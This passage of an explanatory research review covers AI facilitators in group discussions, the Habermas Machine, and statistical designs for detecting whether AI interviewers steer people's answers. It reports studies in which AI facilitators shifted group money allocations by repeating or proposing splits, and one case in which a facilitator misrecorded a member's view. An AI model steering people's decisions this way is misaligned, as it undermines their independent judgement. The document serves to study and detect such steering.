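If they instead treated the three members of a group as separate observations, the p-values are too small, because people who have just agreed on a split will enter nearly the same numbers. With a correlation of 0.8 within groups, the design effect would be $1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. A p-value of 0.001 would then rise to about 0.04, and 18 comparisons would produce an average of 0.7 results that strong by chance alone.

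The two falls are also not fully independent, because both are measured against the same rounds without a facilitator. If the groups in those rounds happened to favour the charity more than usual, both strategies would appear to reduce its share. The comparison used only the final splits. Subtracting what people had privately chosen before the discussion would have removed some of the chance differences between groups.

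Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini increased the share for an animal welfare charity in the first experiment. That experiment had no rounds without a facilitator, so the comparison seems to be with different people, from the second experiment, which makes it even weaker.

The facilitators had little effect on how much money the Global Fund for Women received. If every round had counted equally, the two together would have cost it about $65 of the $6,281 given away in the second experiment. A five-point shift in a city's budget would matter much more, and nobody in the discussion would have seen it, because overall agreement was about the same with or without a facilitator.

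The experiment had no human facilitator for comparison, so it can't show whether a person who recapped the discussion would have changed the allocation of money just as much. Parisi and colleagues considered a human facilitator too expensive and pointed out that five-minute meetings rarely have one.

### Repeated proposals as anchors

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating unusual proposals until they became anchors. Suppose three members propose giving a charity 20%, 30% and 70%. If each person settles on the average of the numbers they have read, and every mention counts equally, the group will end at

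$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i n_i x_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

where $x_i$ is a proposal and $n_i$ is how often it has appeared. With one mention each, the result is 40%. If the facilitator repeats only the 70%, it rises to 47.5%. Repeating all three proposals once would leave it at 40%, so what matters is which proposals the facilitator repeats.

In one published transcript, a Gemini-led group discussed two animal charities and one for orphans. One member suggested a split of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another had given everything to the animal charities but was willing to change. Gemini restated both splits and later asked the group to accept 50%, 50% and nothing for the orphans, and everyone agreed. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the first member had offered to go up to 50% for each animal charity before Gemini asked, so the group may have agreed on that split anyway.

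A GPT-5 mini transcript shows two more direct ways to influence a group. The facilitator opened by offering three ready-made splits, and two of the three members picked from them. Later it seems to have misread one member, who had first wanted 20% for rainforests, 40% for children and 40% for Sudan. After some confusing messages, that person confirmed "20 for rainforest", but the facilitator recorded 40% for rainforests and 20% for Sudan. Its last proposal, made four seconds before time ran out, therefore gave Sudan 45% instead of 52%.

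The researchers' evidence for the mechanism comes from reading transcripts and counting common words. It shows that facilitators restated people's splits, but not that the restatements changed anyone's mind. If repetition were the main cause, the summarising facilitator should have moved the most money. However, the fall was larger with the principles-based facilitator (5.5 points, against 3.8), which wrote less and mainly asked questions, though this difference may well be due to chance.

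The incentive to agree also matters, because people who want to match each other's answers can settle on any number shown on the screen. A group might therefore adopt the facilitator's figure without anyone changing their view of the charities. This effect could be weaker in a deliberative poll, where nobody has to agree.

### Pooling what each member knows

There is no right way to divide money among charities, which makes it hard to judge whether a group has decided well. Psychologists often test this with a hidden profile task, in which each member gets only part of the information. The best option looks mediocre to most or all members until they combine what they know. An expert panel can face the same difficulty when, for example, only one doctor has seen a drug's late side effects.

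In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city scored 6 on the full set of facts and the runner-up scored 2. But on the facts in any one member's briefing, the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2.

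Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, some had an extra participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds. The 1,475 participants included the 70 human facilitators, who had instructions but were not professionals.

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. So quieter people did contribute more in this experiment, unlike in the charity one.

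Groups with GPT-4o did not make better decisions. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 30% for groups with a human facilitator and 31% for groups with no facilitator, and these differences could be due to chance. One reason is that the extra facts hardly changed which city the shared evidence favoured. If each group had added up the facts its members mentioned, 63% of GPT-4o's groups and 60% of unfacilitated groups would have chosen correctly. Most of the groups whose shared facts favoured the best city still chose another. Facts about the runner-up, which everyone had initially preferred, were more strongly related to the final choice than facts about the best city.

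Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, reported a much better result. In their study, 138 groups of three each chose one of three candidates for a university post. Some groups had no facilitator, some had one that wrote to the whole group, and some had a private assistant for each member. After each new message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against the emerging favourite. It then wrote the highest-scoring kind of message if the score was above 70 out of 100.

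Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups chose the right candidate (32.6%). With the shared facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), as did 26 with private assistants. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The facilitated groups' odds of success were 2.7 times as high (95% interval 1.3 to 5.6). Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups, most because someone hadn't cast a final vote. They set the exclusion rules in advance, but the exclusions could bias the comparison if facilitators affected who stayed to the end.

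### Why the results differ

The newer model is only one of many differences between the two experiments.

| | *Bringing Everyone to the Table* | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| Members' first impressions | All favour the same wrong city | Each favours a different candidate, one of them correct |
| How to identify the best option | Members weigh good and bad facts | Count the "exceptional" ratings |
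| What the facilitator knows in advance | Nothing about the cities | Which attributes members have information on, but not the ratings |
| When it writes | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When it expects a message to help |
| A correct decision | Most members report the best city | All members vote for the best candidate |

The members' first impressions may matter most. In the hiring task, one person's information pointed to the right candidate, and the other two disagreed with each other. The facilitator only had to keep the group from settling on an answer until they had shared what they knew. In the city task, all five people initially favoured the same wrong option, so nobody had any reason to argue for the right one.

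The hiring task also had a simple rule, which everyone had to understand before starting, that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The facilitator's instructions included a summary template with a count of each candidate's exceptional ratings so far. GPT-5 wasn't given the answer, but once people had mentioned enough ratings, the count in its summary revealed it. GPT-4o was also told to count pros and cons, but members of its groups could disagree about whether a fact counted for or against a city.

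The shared GPT-5 facilitator had access to a list of which attributes each person had information about, so it could ask the right member about teaching or funding. A facilitator in a real meeting often couldn't do this. Groups with this facilitator revealed 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without one. Groups with private assistants did equally well but revealed only 1.9, which is not a reliable increase, so better sharing can't be the whole explanation for the groups' performance.

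Part of the improvement may have come from making people agree. A group in which two members chose the right candidate and one didn't counted as wrong, and members earned a bonus only if all three were right. The probability of success is

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{unanimous}) \times P(\text{right candidate} \mid \text{unanimous})$$

and facilitation raised the odds of unanimity at least fourfold. Suppose 60% of unfacilitated groups were unanimous. Facilitation would then raise this to about 86%. Even if unanimous groups were no more likely than before to be right, the success rate would rise from 33% to 47%, which is more than half the observed gain. Scoring by majority vote, as Alsobay and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain was better judgement.

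The instruction to argue against the emerging favourite also suits this task because two of the three initial favourites were wrong. If a group has settled on the right candidate, a model following this instruction would give strong reasons for choosing a wrong one. In a discussion about values, where no option is correct, it would argue against whichever view was popular.

Researchers could find out which of these differences mattered by running the GPT-5 facilitator on the city task, then removing its advance knowledge and its scoring template one at a time. The evidence so far suggests that a facilitator can help a group use scattered facts when the group knows how to recognise the answer, but few expert panels have a rule for this as clear as counting ratings.

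### The Habermas Machine

The facilitators described so far wrote summaries to help a discussion along, but in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), the summary is the outcome. The system, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes a statement that members of a group are likely to endorse, and the members never talk to each other.

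About five people discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process takes around 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. One language model writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated vote to choose which statements to show.
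5. People rank those statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Each person privately writes a critique, and the system uses these to produce revised statements.
7. People rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule has to work even when some statements are nearly identical. Suppose three members favour a compromise and two favour a bolder statement, and the model has written the compromise in three slightly different ways. If people could vote only for their favourite, each version of the compromise might get one vote, and the bolder statement would win with two. The system uses a rule that avoids this by comparing statements in pairs, so that every version of the compromise beats the bolder statement by three to two.

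Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, with extra training on people's statements and rankings, so the results are evidence about an old system.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for a winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts because the comparison had no critique stage. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

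Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those written by human amateurs. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the two questions that matter most for steering.

The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised version between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received only some of them. People ranked statements higher when the machine had received the critiques.

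Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the larger side's share minus the smaller side's, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose when groups used the machine but not when people only exchanged opinions. Support for majority positions grew, so some of the new agreement probably came from dissenters changing sides.

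In a later trial with a representative sample of the UK population, different groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial questions. The same AI mediator served all the groups, so it could have pushed them that way, but good arguments could also have produced this pattern. Tessler and colleagues found that biases in the mediator's statements didn't explain the movement. This makes a push from the mediator less likely, although their check covered only the biases they measured.

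### Endorsing a statement and deliberating

A system designed to find statements that people endorse may produce vague ones. Suppose the five residents each rate "The town centre should be pleasant for everyone" at 6 out of 7, and rate closing the high street on Saturdays at 7, 7, 5, 3 and 2. The vague statement has the higher average (6 compared with 4.8), and three of the five would rank it first. It would win under almost any voting rule, but the council could not act on it.

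Raters judged the machine's statements more informative than human ones, which is evidence against this worry, at least for groups of five. In a group of a thousand, a specific statement is less likely to suit nearly everyone, and the machine's developers accept that choosing statements by endorsement might then favour short, bland ones.

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design of the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. People in a meeting can question each other, ask for reasons or refuse the terms of the debate. Users of the Habermas Machine can criticise a statement, but their criticism goes only to the machine. Palomo Hernández also points out that a language model drafted the questions and the designers removed those likely to cause offence, so participants had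 no part in setting the agenda.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related argument by Volpe, based on Habermas's work. On this view, Habermas did not want people to steer deliberation towards consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may work against people's freedom to reason together. The paper concludes from such criticism that participants should be able to trace how the system used their contributions and contest the result.

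The developers reply that the statements are proposals that people can amend or reject. They argue that privacy has advantages too, since nobody has to say something unpopular in front of the group. A human facilitator could also use the machine to write a first draft and then let the group discuss it. They concede that people who never meet may not build the trust and empathy that face-to-face discussion can create.

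They also say that "common ground" can include a clear account of what a group disagrees about. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly suggests that the system could highlight disagreement instead of consensus. This would answer part of the objection. In the high street example, a statement that three residents would accept a Saturday closure and two would not, because of deliveries, would be more useful to the council than one all five endorsed. But developers would need a different measure of success, because participants' approval wouldn't show that such a statement is accurate.

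The main experiments can't settle whether the machine supports deliberation or replaces it, because they measured endorsement, ratings and changes of opinion. One could test the critics' claim more directly by asking people a week later to explain the other side's reasons and comparing users of the machine with people who had talked to each other.

### Later tests

The summarising facilitator in the charity experiments drew on the Habermas Machine, and it did not reliably increase consensus. This is weak evidence against the Habermas Machine, because the charity version was a single model with written instructions and had no predicted rankings, vote or critique stage. The groups in the charity experiments also agreed easily without help.

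*Habermolt* (2026) goes further than the Habermas Machine by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Its developers used ten deliberations to test several ways of turning the representatives' opinions into a consensus statement. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each statement represented a participant better than a statement written in one attempt. The models saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

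The judges also rated how far each statement could guide action, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. This addresses vagueness, since a statement that everyone likes can still score 1. But the test used models to judge whether statements represented people, and a model could miss the same condition that the summary had left out, whereas the resident who wanted later buses would notice the omission.

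## How to test an interviewer for steering

If a group reads only one model's summary of its discussion, nobody can know whether another model's summary would have led to a different decision. Organisers who use one model for a thousand interviews have the same problem. To measure steering, they have to assign respondents at random to at least two interviewers, A and B, and compare the average answers:

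$$S = \bar y_A - \bar y_B$$

If $S$ is larger than chance would explain, at least one of the interviewers has shifted the answers. The formula has no term for what people would have said without any influence, because even a printed form has some influence and so nobody can observe that. Two interviewers that shift answers by the same amount in the same direction will therefore show no difference.

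According to *Determinants of unit nonresponse in multi-mode data collection*, randomly assigning human interviewers is so expensive and hard to organise that most research on interviewer effects uses either face-to-face surveys without random assignment or telephone surveys with few interviewers. Random assignment costs almost nothing with language models, because software can pick the interviewer at random when the respondent opens the link.

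Organisers should choose the interviewer at random only after the respondent has agreed to talk to either one. If people can refuse a voice interviewer and get a text one instead, $S$ will partly reflect who likes talking aloud. *Family Planning for Strangers* describes an experiment that dealt with a similar problem. It tested whether women report contraceptive use accurately to different kinds of interviewers, but only some households contained a woman whom a local interviewer knew. The researchers randomly assigned only those 641 households to an acquaintance, a local stranger or an outsider, so that the three groups would be alike. Organisers also need to track who quits, because if an interviewer annoys a policy's opponents and they leave, it will seem to have raised support for the policy.

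### Choosing the comparison

If both interviewers use the same model with different instructions, $S$ measures the effect of the instructions, and any tendency of the model cancels out. Using two models with the same instructions reveals tendencies that differ between the models, but not those they share.

Comparing a model with a fixed form shows whether switching an existing survey to interviews would break its continuity. The form should include as many follow-up questions as the model asks. Otherwise the number of questions could explain a difference in the answers, as it could in the Ohio State University experiment. Comparing a model with human interviewers is most useful when the model is about to replace them. This comparison needs a large team of interviewers, because with only two or three the result depends heavily on who they are.

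In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) suggests treating each configuration of a model as a separate interviewer and measuring how much of the variance in answers lies between configurations (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). This would give organisers a model equivalent of $\rho$, the interviewers' share of the variance. But a precise estimate requires many configurations. With five, the 95% interval for the typical size of a configuration's effect on answers would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if each configuration interviewed an unlimited number of people.

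Organisers should compare the spread of answers as well as the average, because an agreeable interviewer can push supporters and opponents further apart. They should also check each important answer separately, since in the charity experiments one charity's share fell while overall agreement stayed about the same.

### How many people a test needs

Researchers often plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means the test will detect a real shift of the chosen size four times out of five, and will give a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no shift. If $d$ is the shift in standard deviations, the number of people each interviewer must question is

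$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The table shows the smallest shift that tests of different sizes can reliably detect.

| People per interviewer | Smallest shift (standard deviations) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 | A panel of twelve experts split in two |
| 30 | 0.72 | One interviewer on one topic in the study by Ivey and colleagues |
| 450 | 0.19 | One group in the Ohio State University experiment |
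| 1,570 | 0.10 | A 5-point shift on an evenly split yes-or-no question |
| 4,360 | 0.06 | A 3-point shift on the same question |

The size of the shift to expect depends on the share $\rho$ of the variance that interviewers account for. Two interviewers typically differ by about $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. If $\rho$ is 0.02, the difference is 0.2 standard deviations, and a test would need about 390 people per interviewer. In the Zambian survey, Harling and colleagues found that interviewers accounted for over 15% of the variance on most topics. At 15%, two interviewers would typically differ by 0.55 standard deviations, and about 50 people per interviewer would be enough. If $\rho$ were only 0.001, a test would need nearly 8,000 per interviewer.

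Asking everyone the question privately before the interview can greatly reduce the number of people a test needs. If the first and final answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variance in the final answer, and the number of people needed per interviewer falls from 1,570 to about 565. But people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to steer, so this design may understate the effect on people who are not asked beforehand.

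Other requirements increase the sample size. To test whether a model pushes Democrats and Republicans differently, organisers need about 6,280 people per interviewer to detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between the two effects, even if the parties are equally represented. Checking 20 answers separately would produce one false alarm on average if there were no steering. A strict correction for this raises the number of people needed per interviewer from 1,570 to about 2,990. If the test includes human interviewers or group discussions, the design effect increases these numbers further.

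A large test can also rule out a shift large enough to matter. With 1,570 people in each group, the 95% interval extends about 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The organisers can therefore rule out a shift of 0.1 if the estimate is 0.02 but not if it is 0.05, although neither estimate is statistically significant.

### Why an expert panel can't test its own interviewer

Suppose a hospital asks twelve specialists how many patients will need the leukaemia treatment next year, and each of two models interviews six of them. The specialists' median estimates have a standard deviation of 10 patients. The test could reliably detect a difference of about 16 patients between the two groups, or about 18 with a t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from so few people.

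The anchor in the earlier example moved a specialist's estimate from 30 to 36 patients. If one model shifted everyone's estimate by six patients, splitting the panel between models would detect it only about one time in six. A reliable test would need 44 specialists per model, which may be more than a country has. A smaller test could still reveal an interviewer that steers severely, but finding no clear difference would offer almost no reassurance.

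The organisers therefore have to test the interviewer beforehand, on other people or other questions. Junior doctors or specialists abroad could answer the same questions about their own hospitals, but they may react differently from the panel. The pathologists gave an AI's estimate less weight as they gained experience, so a test on junior doctors might overstate how much the interviewer would steer senior ones.

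Testing the models on other questions makes better use of the twelve specialists. If each answers ten seed questions with one model and ten with the other, in random order, there are 120 answers per model. After adjusting for differences between the questions and between the experts, the smallest consistent push the test could detect is, at best, about 0.36 standard deviations. The test would detect a model that always pushes estimates upwards by at least that much, but not one that pushes them only on leukaemia, perhaps because its training data included optimistic forecasts of demand. The organisers therefore also need to rehearse the real question with people outside the panel.

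### Seed questions and repeat interviews

Seed questions can also show which of two interviewers got the better answers. Suppose the experts' 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time with one interviewer and 80% with the other. Detecting that difference takes about 200 ranges per interviewer, for example from 20 experts answering ten questions each, and more if a few experts account for most of the misses.

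The answers to the seed questions must be unavailable to the model as well. Otherwise its follow-up questions might lead experts towards the truth, and the test would overstate how well it interviews when nobody knows the answer. A hospital's unpublished records are a safer source of seed questions, as are statistics published after the model's training ended, if it can't search the internet.

Organisers can also check that their test can detect steering by adding an interviewer that steers on purpose, for example by mentioning 50 patients before asking for an estimate. If the answers don't change, either people resist this kind of anchor or the test is too weak to detect its effect, and a similar result for the real interviewer would be hard to interpret. Organisers should tell participants about the deliberate steering afterwards.

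For opinions and preferences, a repeat survey after a delay can show whether a shift lasts. Everyone should answer the same fixed form the second time, because another AI interview could influence them again. If respondents interviewed by one model scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than those interviewed by the other at first, and 0.1 higher a month later, about a third of the difference remains. News during the month affects both groups, so it shouldn't distort the comparison.

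A repeat survey has to be large because the remaining shift is usually smaller than the original one. If a quarter of the respondents don't return, detecting a remaining shift of 0.1 takes about 2,090 people per interviewer at the start. The organisers should also compare who dropped out from each interviewer's group, since people who disliked their interviewer may be less willing to come back.

### What simulated respondents can show

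Tests of this size are expensive, and simulated respondents would make them much cheaper. InterviewPlayground, released in October 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to check whether simulations predict how an interviewer will behave with people. Ivey and colleagues tested five systems on 450 people: InterviewGPT, LLMRoleplay, MimiTalk, SparkMe and StorySage, all running on GPT-5.4 mini. Each system interviewed 30 people per topic on the three topics, for up to half an hour each, making 15 studies. Participants could speak their answers, which software transcribed. The same systems then interviewed 30 simulated people per topic.

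Each simulated person had a short description, such as an age and ethnicity, and low, medium or high levels of six traits: knowledge, understanding, self-reflection, memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose. A language model wrote 200 memories for each person. Six were about the topic and drew on findings from published interviews, while the rest covered ordinary life. When the interviewer asked a question, the software retrieved the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a model wrote the reply. Three experts in qualitative research rated excerpts without knowing which were simulated. The simulated people scored 3.51 out of 4 for realism and the real ones 3.34, a difference that could be due to chance.

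Over 12 measures, the average correlation between the simulated and human studies was 0.86. The table shows seven of them.

| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive remarks by the interviewer | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Leading questions | 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Coverage of the topic guide | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Unclear questions | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| Amount of relevant material from respondents | 0.74 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
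| Respondents' overall experience | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.88 |
| Respondents' comfort | 0.60 | 0.13 to 0.85 |

The simulation predicted what the interviewers did better than it predicted how people felt about it. Its ratings for comfort and overall experience were also too low on average, which a correlation doesn't show. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 15 studies as independent even though the studies share five interviewers and three topics. The simulation also wasn't fully independent of the human studies, since Ivey and colleagues used the participants' self-descriptions to set its mix of traits.

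Simulated people who were uncomfortable tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on, while real people more often kept answering and complained afterwards. A simulation may therefore underestimate how often an interviewer presses someone who would rather not answer, and might also miss people who quietly go along with a suggestion.

InterviewPlayground measures interview quality. It can't detect steering, meaning a shift in average answers, because none of its 12 measures records which opinion or number people gave. Its count of leading questions is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether those questions changed any answers or in which direction. An interviewer that led half its respondents towards yes and half towards no would get the same count as one that led everyone towards yes.

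Adding an opinion question to the simulation wouldn't solve this. Simulated people with poor memories are instructed to often accept details that a question presupposes, and knowledgeable ones are instructed to correct false premises. How easily they can be led therefore depends partly on what the designers wrote, and nobody has checked this against how easily real people are led. The human studies couldn't provide that check. They had too few participants to detect modest shifts, and any tendency of GPT-5.4 mini itself would be present in all five interviewers, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

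Organisers could still try twenty sets of instructions on simulated people, discard those that produce many leading questions, and save the expensive human test for the best two or three.

### What each safeguard catches

A test covers only the version and the subject that the organisers tried, so they also need safeguards during the real interviews.

| Safeguard | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
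|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Movement between the first and final answers | Influence from training or briefing material before the first answer |
| Fixed wording for key questions | Differences in how respondents hear the question | A slant in the fixed wording or in the conversation leading up to it |
| No numbers from the interviewer | Numerical anchors | Verbal hints, such as "Isn't that rather low?" |
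| Several models | Tendencies that differ between models | Tendencies that all the models share |
| Transcript checks | Leading and double-barrelled questions | Neutral follow-ups that challenge only one side |
| Respondent approval of the record | Obvious recording errors | Influence that the respondent didn't notice |
| Published prompts and model versions | Slanted instructions, if outsiders read them | Habits from the model's training |
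| A human facilitator on call | Problems that respondents report | Steering that respondents enjoy or don't notice |

Banning numbers is the easiest of these to enforce. Software can block any message from the interviewer containing a figure that the respondent hasn't given and the organisers haven't approved.

Using several models helps even when the panel is too small to detect steering. If the organisers divide the experts equally among three models whose steering effects are independent, the typical error that steering adds to the panel's average is about 40% smaller than with one model. The reduction is smaller if the models learned similar habits from similar data.

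Transcript checks are less reliable than they look if leading questions are rare. Suppose 1,000 interviews contain 30,000 questions, 2% of them leading. A model that catches 80% of the leading questions and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce 1,950 flags, only about a quarter of them correct. People have to review the flags and read some unflagged interviews to find out what the model misses. Rothschild and colleagues advise against relying only on language models to evaluate other language models, partly because models tend to prefer text written by models.

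In an example from their report, researchers review a random 10% of interviews in full. If ten of 1,000 interviews contain a serious fault, reading 100 gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one. They also recommend a soft launch, in which researchers conduct a few real interviews and read the transcripts before continuing. Thirty such interviews have a 79% chance of revealing a fault that affects one interview in 20, but a 26% chance if the fault affects one in 100. Reading transcripts one at a time will not reveal that a model asks supporters for reasons and opponents for exceptions, so reviewers should also count each type of follow-up by the respondent's initial view.

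An on-call facilitator can help only when participants ask. In the study by Ivey and colleagues, participants could press a button to report a harmful or offensive question, which made the model change its line of questioning and sent a record to the researchers. A button suits people who don't want to complain to the interviewer directly. But an expert has no reason to press it when the model has just praised their overconfident range. For a small expert panel, a human could instead ask for the probabilities and let the model explain the method and take notes.

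Publishing the prompt and the model version lets other researchers repeat the test, but only until the supplier updates the model. Rothschild and colleagues suggest regularly running the same test conversations through the system. If the follow-up questions change noticeably, the organisers can pause the interviews and test the model again.

### Guidance from professional bodies

AAPOR's members amended their ethics code in June 2026 to cover AI. The *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to disclose the scripts for AI interviews and any instructions to chatbots when they release results. They must also describe what the AI did and how people checked it, or say that they don't know.

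The code doesn't list the version of the interviewing model among its required disclosures. Rothschild and colleagues include it in a longer list for researchers who want their work to be reproducible, along with the model's settings and whether the transcripts are available. They urge journals to require everything on that list, but acknowledge that researchers who rent an interviewing system may not know which model it uses.

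Neither document requires a randomised test for steering or sets a limit on how much steering is acceptable. Rothschild and colleagues deliberately avoid universal thresholds and leave researchers to set criteria for each use. They recommend checking whether different models or instructions get different answers, and they consider an interviewer that can write its own questions riskier than one that only reads questions aloud.

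A survey could follow this guidance and still mislead readers through its margin of error. One of the task force's sample statements describes 1,000 telephone interviews by an AI and gives a margin of 4 percentage points. The calculation allows for weighting but not for one interviewer having questioned everyone. The statement warns that AI interviewing can introduce error or bias, but readers can't tell whether that might mean half a point or ten points. Reporting the result of a randomised comparison beside the margin would give them some idea of its size.

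The research association ESOMAR and the International Chamber of Commerce publish an international code for market and opinion research (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). The code requires separate consent for "non-research activity", which includes action intended to change the opinions of someone whose data researchers have collected. Deliberate steering of respondents could count as non-research activity, but accidental steering would not. But the code also requires researchers to disclose known or suspected biases and, if clients ask, to let them arrange independent checks on the quality of the data collection.

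A client could use that right to have someone outside the company run the comparison between interviewers. ESOMAR has also published 20 questions for buyers of AI-based research services. Buyers of AI interviews should ask how many people the supplier randomly assigned to each version of its interviewer, and how much the average answers differed between versions.
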